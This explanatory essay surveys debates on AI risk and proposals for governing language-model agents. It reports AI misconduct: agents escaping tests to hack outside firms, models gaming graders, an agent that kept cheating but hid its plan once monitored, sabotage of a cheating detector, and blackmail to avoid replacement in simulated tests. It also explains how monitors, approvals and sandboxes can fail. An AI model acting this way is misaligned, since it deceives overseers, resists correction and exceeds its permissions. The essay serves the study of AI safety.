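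The first big argument over these powers concerns unreleased agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and formally requested information, as Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

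Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to call an escaped agent a system "put into service". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

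The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports Scannell, because it excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a related point in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on sale, and an escaped test model has affected the world without going on sale.

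The Commission says that a model's life begins with its first large training run, and that the duty to manage its risks lasts from then until its retirement. The two-week notification rule supports this, since it can apply before training has finished. So Scannell's "very clearly" goes too far, at least for a model that the developer intends to sell. His reading seems better for a purely experimental model. The Commission's guidelines narrow that gap somewhat by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells to others. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

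Brussels has already applied the wider reading once. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report about an incident in May, when the company's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. But a power that applies only after a model escapes cannot prevent that escape. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict models' access to the internet until developers had fixed the safety problems. For now, the AI Office is requesting information, first from providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office is asking, among other things, whether those companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

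## Whether language models refute the older risk arguments (2021–2026)

Regulators who ask whether a model could escape its test environment are treating it somewhat like the goal-pursuing agent Bostrom described. A few years earlier, some researchers would have called that a mistake, because they thought language models had shown the older arguments about AI risk to be wrong, or at least to be about a kind of system nobody was building. Their opponents expected the arguments to apply again once developers trained the same models to act.

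### How a text-only system can deceive

In 2021, soon after GPT-3 appeared, Kenton and colleagues asked what could go wrong with a system that only writes, since alignment research had mostly assumed one that acts on a person's behalf. They left out malicious users and looked at harm that designers cause by accident, through unsuitable training data, a badly chosen training method, or a failure to plan for unfamiliar situations. For example, when a group of doctors tried GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, it answered a question about suicide with encouragement, which poor training data can explain without any hidden goal.

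Their main concerns were deception and manipulation. They adapted a definition of deception from biologists who study animal signals. A system deceives a person if she responds to its words or silence in a way that benefits the system and would make sense if a certain claim were true, but the claim is false. The definition does not require intent. "Benefit" can mean a lower error or a higher reward in training, or progress toward a goal that observers infer from the system's behaviour. A false statement that does not benefit the system counts as an error. This distinction is useful because designers can change what a system gains from deception, but they may never eliminate every error.

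GPT-4's message to the TaskRabbit worker in 2023 roughly fits this definition. The worker read that his customer had a vision impairment and sent the answer to the puzzle, a sensible response to someone who couldn't see it. But GPT-4 lied to carry out an instruction that researchers had typed into the prompt, and training had not specifically given it the goal of opening a 2Captcha account. Much of the later dispute is about whether goals that come from a prompt are as dangerous as goals that come from training.

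Manipulation was harder to define. Kenton and colleagues counted a person's response as manipulated if it benefited the system and resulted from the system bypassing the person's reasoning, inducing a faulty belief or emotion, or applying pressure. They admitted that this definition was too broad, since it could cover a frightening picture on a cigarette packet. They worried most that a system might manipulate the people who rate its answers into rating them higher, or persuade a person guarding it to give it access to the internet.

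The clearest examples at the time of language systems gaming an objective came from training by reward. A program that learned to negotiate by playing against itself had also learned to deceive, though nobody had designed it to. Another program, trained to write summaries, eventually produced ones that its reward model scored highly but human readers rated poorly. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, and it was not obvious that this would lead to the same faults.

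### A model that plays characters

In 2022, some alignment researchers began to describe GPT-3 and similar models as simulators. On this view, a language model is something like a set of physical laws, and the characters in its text are like the objects that obey them. The laws of physics can produce a person with plans or a falling rock, and they apply in the same way whether or not the plans succeed. Similarly, in this account, a language model can write a scheming villain, the detective who catches him, or a weather forecast without sharing the characters' goals.

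The argument rests on what prediction rewards. Suppose a story breaks off as a burglar reaches a safe, and that in 70 percent of similar stories she gets caught. If the model gives a probability *q* to her being caught, its average penalty in training is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* is 0.7, so the predictor does best by matching the mixture of outcomes in its data, including the failures. A model that gave the burglar a 95 percent chance of escaping would have an average penalty of about 2.11. By contrast, a system rewarded for every escape would learn to write an escape every time.

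The training text also exists already, so no prediction can change what comes next. During this kind of training, the model gains nothing by influencing the world, choosing its own prompts or staying switched on. Unlike Bostrom's agent that calculates pi, which has a reason to avoid shutdown, a model predicting a scene has no similar reason to prolong it.

Older writers had mostly assumed that the trained system was itself the agent, so whatever the system optimized for was the agent's goal. A simulator is distinct from the characters it simulates, so their goals can differ from what it optimizes for. The philosopher David Chalmers had compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents. A short prompt can replace one character with another that has opposite aims.

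The idea that people would have to give a capable AI its goal in a formal language also seemed out of date. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essay written about ten years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, revisits the book's discussion of AI as a software engineer. Bostrom imagined a programmer writing a formal test of success and the AI searching for anything that passes, which might turn out to be a solution that ruins the world. But by 2024 programmers could describe what they wanted in ordinary English, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually understood what they meant. The essay concludes that very high estimates of the danger came partly from a time when people could hardly imagine general intelligence as anything other than this kind of search.

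That is a fair criticism of one proposed route to disaster, but it does not cover a system that understands a request and does something else. The essay also leaves open the possibility that models have hidden goals. The simulator argument has a similar limit. A model that can write a convincing schemer can also write the emails a schemer would send, and it can send them if someone has connected it to an email account. *Language models are not inherently safe* is by a writer who had once recommended language models as a way to get intelligence without agency and later abandoned that view.

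### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, who had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, criticized the classic texts on more technical grounds in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He worried that campaigners in Washington were using unsound arguments to ask for laws. He also had a personal reason to be annoyed, because he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about why optimal agents seek power.

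Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize its reward signal. He expected such a system, once intelligent enough, to take control of the signal itself, which researchers call wireheading. Turner called this nonsense. He argued that in modern methods, reward is a number that determines how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the network after an action. He compared it to a chisel, which shapes a statue without making the statue want to be chiselled. Training might produce a system that cares about reward, he said, but somebody would have to show this. Turner added that Bostrom had dismissed what became one of the best tools for making AI systems behave, since OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make GPT-4 helpful.

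He drew a related distinction about OpenAI's boat, which went in circles because training had directly reinforced that behavior. A future AI that worked out for itself how to seize its reward signal would instead be generalizing to something it had never done. Calling both reward hacking wrongly suggests that the boat's behavior is evidence that an AI would seize its reward signal.

Turner also criticized the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, meaning an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. In one version, described by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, an AI that really does what its developers want needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because whatever it wants, it will behave well during training to survive. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training seems more likely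 to produce one.

Turner, drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. If a network is trained on the correct sums for a small share of these pairs, nearly all the mathematical functions that fit those examples give wrong answers for the rest. Yet trained networks do learn to add pairs they have not seen. Training heavily favours some solutions over others, so the number of possible solutions is little guide to which one a network will learn.

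Defenders of the counting argument replied that they had never meant to count functions in this way. Others pointed out that some programs search directly for high reward, such as game-playing systems that look many moves ahead. One commenter largely agreed with Turner that enlarging networks and adding light training from human feedback would probably not create a schemer, but put the chance closer to 5 percent than 0.1 percent.

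Turner said at the start that he was not discussing systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. A reader asked about training a model on tasks scored by their outcomes for so long that it learned to pursue results in many settings. Turner answered that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He also worried about people using scaffolding to turn models into agents and setting them to work on large projects. He thought it reasonable for governments to prepare a response in case they observed an AI seeking power by itself, but not to legislate as if that were the likely result.

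### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed the older risk arguments without relying on how language models work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treated AI as a powerful general technology, like electricity, that people adopt gradually and can keep under control. They called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed.

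Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because they thought research might show the true risk to be zero. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. The chance of a nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that have not happened yet.

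Their main argument was that organizations won't trust an AI system with a large job until it has succeeded at many small ones, so a system that takes instructions too literally will fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, the company will switch it off and redesign it. They saw deception during testing as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage, because developers can inspect the inside of the model. They also wanted most defences to be outside the model, in better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, which would help against criminals as well as misaligned AI.

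Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged one notorious exception, training a system by reinforcement learning to optimize a single objective over a long period, and mentioned the boat-racing agent as an example. But they expected agents built this way to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real situations. This prediction was testable, and companies were already training agents in much this way.

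The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputed six claims, including that people can control AI safely without aligning it, and that they can treat speculative risks as a separate category with lower priority. The second objection seems right. Speculative risks differ from others in the kind of uncertainty, not the amount, and astronomers did not give the asteroid less attention just because its true odds might be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor, who did want more research on the risks, can answer that watching an asteroid does little harm, whereas restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave defenders without good tools.

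The adoption argument has a different weakness. It depends on a system's early failures being visible and harmless. A model that cheats only when nobody is likely to notice could pass many small tests, and a capable agent could do damage during a single test.

### Putting the predictor in a loop

Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), written soon after AutoGPT appeared, was an early reply to the view that language models are not agents. The model inside a program like AutoGPT still only predicts text, but the whole system pursues a goal. One user had already instructed a version of AutoGPT, called ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. It was too incompetent to make progress, but Herd expected every improvement in the underlying model to make such systems more capable.

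This answers the claim that a simulator is safe because it has no goal, since the person who writes the prompt supplies one. It is a weaker answer to Turner, who already accepted that people might build dangerous agents with scaffolding and was arguing only about goals nobody asked for.

Herd also saw an advantage in agents that took their goals in English and reasoned in English, because people could read their plans. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* went further and argued that developers should favour such agents over systems whose goals come entirely from a mathematical objective. If an agent keeps its goals and plans in a text file, a person can open the file and change them. This helps only if the text describes what actually drives the agent's behaviour.

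Herd had predicted an internet full of these agents within a year, and he later admitted that progress had been slower than he expected. The agents read web pages badly until developers gave them vision. They also reasoned poorly over many steps, because people seldom write down every step of their thinking and the models had few examples to imitate. Developers solved the reasoning problem with a different kind of training.

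### Rewarding the whole attempt

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for a similar model, R1, in January 2025. In its simplest form, the method has four steps.

1. A pretrained language model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and writes several attempts. Each contains a long stretch of reasoning and a final answer.
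2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It makes every word in the better attempts more likely and every word in the worse ones less likely, then repeats the process with new problems.

DeepSeek calculated the strength of the adjustment for attempt *i* as

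*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

If two attempts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek used this method, without any human-written solutions, to raise a model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

To train agents, developers replace the question with a task that may take hundreds of steps, and they score the attempt only at the end. Training on that single score may make every step of a successful attempt more likely. If an agent works honestly for 149 steps and then passes by altering the test at step 150, training reinforces the alteration along with the honest work.

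The formula supports Turner on one point, because the reward sets the size of an adjustment and the model may never receive that number as input. But the method also removes what had made prediction seem safe. The model's actions now determine what text it receives next, so the text no longer exists in advance, and the model can earn more reward by influencing its surroundings. It also no longer does best by failing as often as people do. Access, information and extra computing time, which were intermediate goals in Bostrom's argument, help with many tasks, so training can reinforce getting them. Training also rewards the model's reasoning only through the result, so it does little to keep that reasoning understandable to people.

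Some researchers nevertheless preferred this route to making the bare predictor more capable, because a monitor can read the reasoning that a model puts into words. A larger predictor does more of its reasoning inside the network. The argument that the old incentives have returned in full also has a gap. An agent trained on separate tasks is not rewarded for what happens after each one ends, so it may learn to do anything that helps it finish a task without forming plans that extend beyond it.

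### Cheating in training and in tests

The first strong evidence about these models concerned how they behaved when tested. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 percent. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the rates differed at least partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one attempt, the model was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that instead.

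METR then asked o3 whether its approach had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no in all ten trials. This complicates Bostrom's example. His programmer got a terrible outcome because her formal test failed to capture what she meant, but o3 could apparently tell what its users meant. It cheated anyway, so anyone who hoped that understanding instructions would be enough had to explain why.

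In March 2025, OpenAI had studied the problem during training, using a second model to watch an agent that was learning to program. The second model caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized the agent whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the agent still cheated but stopped writing the plan down. So the readable thoughts that Herd valued can help people catch misconduct, but developers can make them unreliable by penalizing what they reveal.

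An Anthropic experiment published in November 2025 tested whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also misbehaves in other ways. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. After learning to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12 percent of the time. They then gave it the kind of training used for chat assistants, after which it behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

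The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but the spread to other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to play a dishonest character when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. This fits the simulator view well, even though the model was trained by reward.

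Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's best-known experiments, published in June 2025 under the name "agentic misalignment", tested for behavior closer to what Bostrom had feared. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the main test, they instructed the model to advance American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. The model could send messages without approval.

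The researchers ran this test 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. OpenAI's o3 misunderstood the original scenario, and in an adapted version it used blackmail in 9 percent of runs. Further tests showed that either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals alone could set off harmful behaviour. Instructing the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

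GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model like o1 or R1, so its high rate suggests that this behaviour does not require long reinforcement learning. The low rate in o3 suggests that such training is not enough to produce it. The results are therefore poor evidence that the new training brought back the old dangers, but better evidence that a model with a goal in its prompt can arrive at harmful means without anyone suggesting them.

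Critics could object that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had placed the damaging secret right beside the shutdown plan and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. They also knew of no such case in real use. A model trained on many thrillers might simply continue the plot. In July 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute compared studies of AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. They wrote that researchers in both fields had relied too much on striking anecdotes, used weak controls, and described behaviour in human terms without enough reason.

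Anthropic tried to measure how suspicion of being tested affects a model's behavior by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model used blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. Tests might therefore understate the danger, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the same details of a run may have affected both the model's conclusion and its behavior.

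Because the scenario was contrived, the 96 percent figure cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour will happen. The contrivance matters less when deciding whether to give a model unsupervised access to email. A model with that access will eventually encounter strange combinations of facts, and a threat is equally serious for the executive who receives it whether or not the model was playing a part.

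### What each side has had to give up

People who held the older view can no longer say that a highly capable AI must be a maximizer with one fixed goal, or that it will take instructions with disastrous literalness. Language models became useful to more than a billion people without either property. The argument that training by reward automatically creates a system that wants reward has also lost much of its force. 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026), wrote that once-theoretical arguments about loss of control were being "borne out by reality". That is true of some of these arguments. The incidents support the claim that agents will exploit a flawed score and gain access along the way, but they are much weaker evidence of lasting ambitions of the kind Bostrom described.

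The critics have had to give up the idea that language models are safe because they aren't agents, and the expectation that agents trained on long tasks would mostly be ineffective. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $917. The newsletter questioned several details but accepted that the project added to mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan described their position on loss-of-control incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Turner has had less to retract because he excluded training on long tasks from his argument from the start. But the leading models are now trained this way, so his essay gives little reassurance about them.

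The remaining disagreement is about causes. Dan Shipper, the chief executive of the media company Every, rejected talk of scheming after the July attack, pointing out in Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) that the model was trained to be unusually persistent and had no cyber safeguards. He may well be right, but a persistent agent that breaks into another company is still misaligned in the sense used here, and OpenAI itself called the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The cause matters mainly because it affects what people should expect next.

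| Explanation of the bad behaviour | If developers repair the flawed scores used in training | In dull work with no score and no threat |
|---|---|---|
| The model has lasting goals of its own | It continues, perhaps better hidden | It appears whenever it would help those goals |
| Training reinforced particular habits | It becomes rarer | It appears mainly where the work resembles training |
| The model plays a character that the text suggests | It depends on what character the repaired training suggests | It is rare, because little in the text calls for it |

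An experiment could distinguish between these explanations fairly well. Developers would give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks, using flawed scores for some copies and repaired scores for others. They would then give the copies ordinary office jobs and count how often each one acquired access it did not need, hid what it had done or resisted correction. If those rates rose with the amount of training even when the scores were repaired, and the behaviour served the same ends in unrelated jobs, the older argument would be much stronger. If the rates fell close to zero, Turner's account would look right. The test would work only if the models could not tell they were being tested, so the most convincing evidence may have to come from records of real use, which the companies hold.

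## Early proposals for governing language-model agents (2023–2026)

In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the video game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that turned the model into an agent. By default the user had to approve each of the agent's commands, but a "continuous mode" skipped that step. AutoGPT rarely finished anything useful, but it mattered for policy because it was free, so anyone with access to GPT-4 could run an agent and decide whether a person checked its steps.

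Companies then built their own agents. By April 2025, OpenAI's Operator, Google's Project Mariner and Anthropic's Computer Use could order groceries or book flights by clicking and typing in a web browser, although AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) called their performance unreliable. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked better. Developers could train them on tasks that a computer can check, and programmers could test the results and undo mistakes. An agent's purchases are harder to check and undo.

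### How quickly agents improved

METR measures this progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

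P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

METR put the horizon of the best models at about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. An increase from 1 hour to 27 over 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. METR's own estimate is one every 3.6 months.

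The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour figure alone were wrong by that much, the doubling time would be between 3.4 and 5.6 months, which is still fast.

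*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects comparisons with older models, since the best models had horizons longer than 30 minutes by 2025.

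A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a business could hand over more than three days of an employee's work and get the result the same day, but with only about an even chance that it is right. Progress has also been slower where a computer can't check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

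### Rules for how people use agents

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first detailed proposal, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). Shavit and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree and did not try to draw a line between agents and other AI systems. A system has more agency if it can pursue harder goals, cope with more complicated surroundings, adapt to surprises and work with less supervision. They also assumed that people set the goals, so their paper is closer to product safety than to Bostrom's argument about resources and survival.

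In one example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained the model better, the company that built the agent could have made it ask before spending, the user could have kept control of the credit card, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated harm. Agreed practices would help show who had been careless.

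"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", a 2023 OpenAI paper, proposed seven practices. Companies or users would test an agent on the job it is meant to do, limit its actions and require approval for the most serious ones, and give it cautious defaults, such as not spending money unnecessarily. They would also show users what the agent is doing, have a second AI system monitor it, make it traceable to a person, and make sure someone can switch it off.

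Approval works only if the person understands the request. Someone who has to approve dozens of actions an hour will soon click "yes" without reading. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggested logging less serious actions for the user to read afterwards, and noted that actions reviewed this way should be easier to reverse. An agent might also get around a ban by writing to a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action.

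A monitor can read far more of the log than a person can, but it adds to the computing bill, and can double it if the monitor is the same model as the agent. Hidden instructions in a web page that hijack the agent may also hijack the monitor, in which case nobody is warned.

Switching an agent off can also leave a task half done. If it stops after sending two of five invitations to a meeting, two people may turn up without the other three. Shavit and colleagues suggested that an agent prepare for this, for example with a script that tells the guests the agent has stopped. Anyone who stops an agent should also be able to stop the other agents it has started. If the user can't or won't stop an agent, the company running it or the owner of the computer chips it runs on could.

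The paper acknowledges that it does not cover how to protect agents from hijackers. It also warns that existing sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) may not contain a highly capable agent. It leaves open how to test one without risking a real escape, a question to which OpenAI still had no good answer in the summer of 2026.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues, addresses a more basic problem, that outsiders often cannot tell where agents are operating or for whom. It considers identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A shop could use an identifier to learn that its customer is an agent and which company or person is responsible for it. Shavit and colleagues had compared such identifiers to business registrations. They thought identifiers should often be optional, to protect privacy, but that a bank could refuse to deal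 with an agent that had none.

A company cannot create such a system alone, because an identifier is useful only if other companies recognize it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan's team called for shared systems outside any one agent that could link agents to their owners, report incidents and reverse some harmful actions. Websites similarly rely on a common system of certificates to prove who runs them. Another article in AI Frontiers also proposed limiting what agents can do in the financial system, to stop a rogue agent from acquiring a lot of money.

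Identifiers work best for agents whose owners have little to hide. Criminals have a strong incentive to forge identifiers, and the victim of a hack has no opportunity to ask for one.

### A bar on long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made a more drastic proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. They argued that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". The group included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield.

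The definition covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better advance a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its long-term reward. If people might someday withhold the reward, a very capable agent can get more of it by taking control of whatever delivers it. The agent then has to stop anyone from taking that control back.

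The lead author, Michael Cohen, set out the assumptions in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, drawing on his earlier technical work. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and must gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must consider it possible that interfering with its reward would benefit it, be able to try this without giving up much, and have some way to succeed. Cohen presented this as a claim about one category of agent, not a forecast that developers would build it.

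The further ahead an agent plans, the more it can gain by preventing people from stopping it. Suppose an agent has seized control of its reward and gets one point a day until somebody stops it, which has a chance *p* of happening each day. Its expected total is 1/*p*, so cutting the daily risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises that total from 100 points to 1,000. A further cut would bring another large gain, so the agent always has a use for more protection. But if it cares only about the next ten days, the same cut from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises its expected total from about 9.6 points to just under 10.

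Cohen had used the same logic to design a safer agent. It talks to a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only its reward in the current session. When the person presses a button to leave, the session ends before the door opens, so the agent gains no reward from affecting the world outside. He admitted that the design would be inconvenient for some commercial uses.

The assumption about interfering with reward is the most doubtful, because Turner and others dispute that training by reward produces a system that wants reward. Cohen and colleagues did not expect tests to settle the matter for very capable agents, since giving an agent a real chance to escape would be dangerous and it might recognize a fake one. Cohen pointed out that a test could work for years, with hundreds of papers supporting it, and then fail on the first agent that recognizes it as a test.

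Regulators would therefore have to identify dangerous systems before anyone built them. They would list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate the computing power and type of training that could produce them. They would treat any long-term planning agent trained with that much computing power as dangerously capable, even if nobody had seen it do anything wrong. The proposal also included mandatory reporting and controls on production. Cohen accepted that the proposal would stop some harmless systems.

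The proposed rule is less clear than the argument for it. Asked in an early September 2024 interview for a limit on training computation, Cohen suggested 10 to the "20 something" operations, or maybe 10 to the "30 something", which ranges from well below the EU's threshold to far above it. He would also have exempted systems that purely imitate people. At the time, he thought chat models got their strength from imitation and were only weak products of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1 later that month. The leading models now get so much reinforcement learning that few could qualify for the exemption, but most of that training consists of separate tasks. Whether the rule covers them depends on what counts as a "long" period, which the definition doesn't specify.

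In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) shared the concern about long-term planning but thought training computation was the wrong thing to measure, because an agent can gain much of its ability by computing more while it runs. Computation at run time is also difficult to measure, because several copies can work on a problem in parallel and one run can reuse results from another. He proposed limiting the number of actions an agent takes on its own. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very little risk, so the limit can rise as evidence accumulates.

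Actions are easier to record than intentions, and the rule applies no matter how a developer built the agent. But it counts actions rather than effects, and a coding agent can write a program that makes a thousand changes and start it with one command. Osogami assumes that developers can rule out any single action that is harmful by itself, which is difficult when the action is to run whatever code the agent has written. The rule also relies on past good behaviour, evidence that Cohen and colleagues expected to fail with the most capable agents.

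*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and controlling an agent's degree of agency directly. If the measurement is reliable, this would remove the need for stand-ins such as computing power or the number of steps.

### Evidence before an irreversible action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes letting AI agents plan freely but giving them no power to carry out certain high-risk actions themselves. This resembles the rule for doctors in the United States, who can reason about a patient however they like but need a valid federal registration to prescribe a controlled drug.

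Suppose that a coding agent has finished a repair and wants to put the new program live.

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A control program gives this request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects digitally signed statements from independent services. One confirms that the program passed its tests, another that two people approved the code, and another that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each statement carries the request's number and soon expires.
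3. The control program checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. It refuses if anything is missing.
4. If the evidence is complete, the control program carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The agent cannot forge the evidence because it does not have the other services' signing keys, and it cannot reuse an old statement because the number would not match. The control program doesn't need to determine whether a bad request comes from a hijacked agent, a misaligned one or an honest mistake. An organization could apply the same checks to its human staff.

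Salfeld-Nebgen built a working demonstration but acknowledges several limits. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions are high-risk. A statement may be false when a service signs it, or become false before the action happens. Collecting evidence also takes time, so the method suits a few serious actions better than thousands of routine ones. An agent can also divide a harmful plan into steps that each have the required evidence.

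Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, concentrate on this last problem. Reading a customer database is normally harmless, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking data. They propose a rule that estimates

P(violation) = *f*(agent, steps so far, proposed next step, state of the organization)

before every step. Ordinary permissions are a special case that ignores the steps so far. If the estimate is too high, the organization can block the step or ask a person, who should then see the history that made it suspicious. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it leaves open how well anyone can estimate that probability.

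### An agent that pays the bills

Suppose a furniture maker gives an agent access to its email and bank account and tells it to pay suppliers on time. Under the usage practices, the owner must approve any payment above €5,000, and the agent keeps a log. Under the action-based approach, the bank releases a payment only if the warehouse has confirmed a delivery and the account number is on a supplier list that the agent cannot edit.

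| What happens | Usage practices | Bar on long-term planning agents | Evidence before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster emails one false invoice for €40,000 | Caught if the owner reads the request carefully | Missed | Caught, because nothing was delivered |
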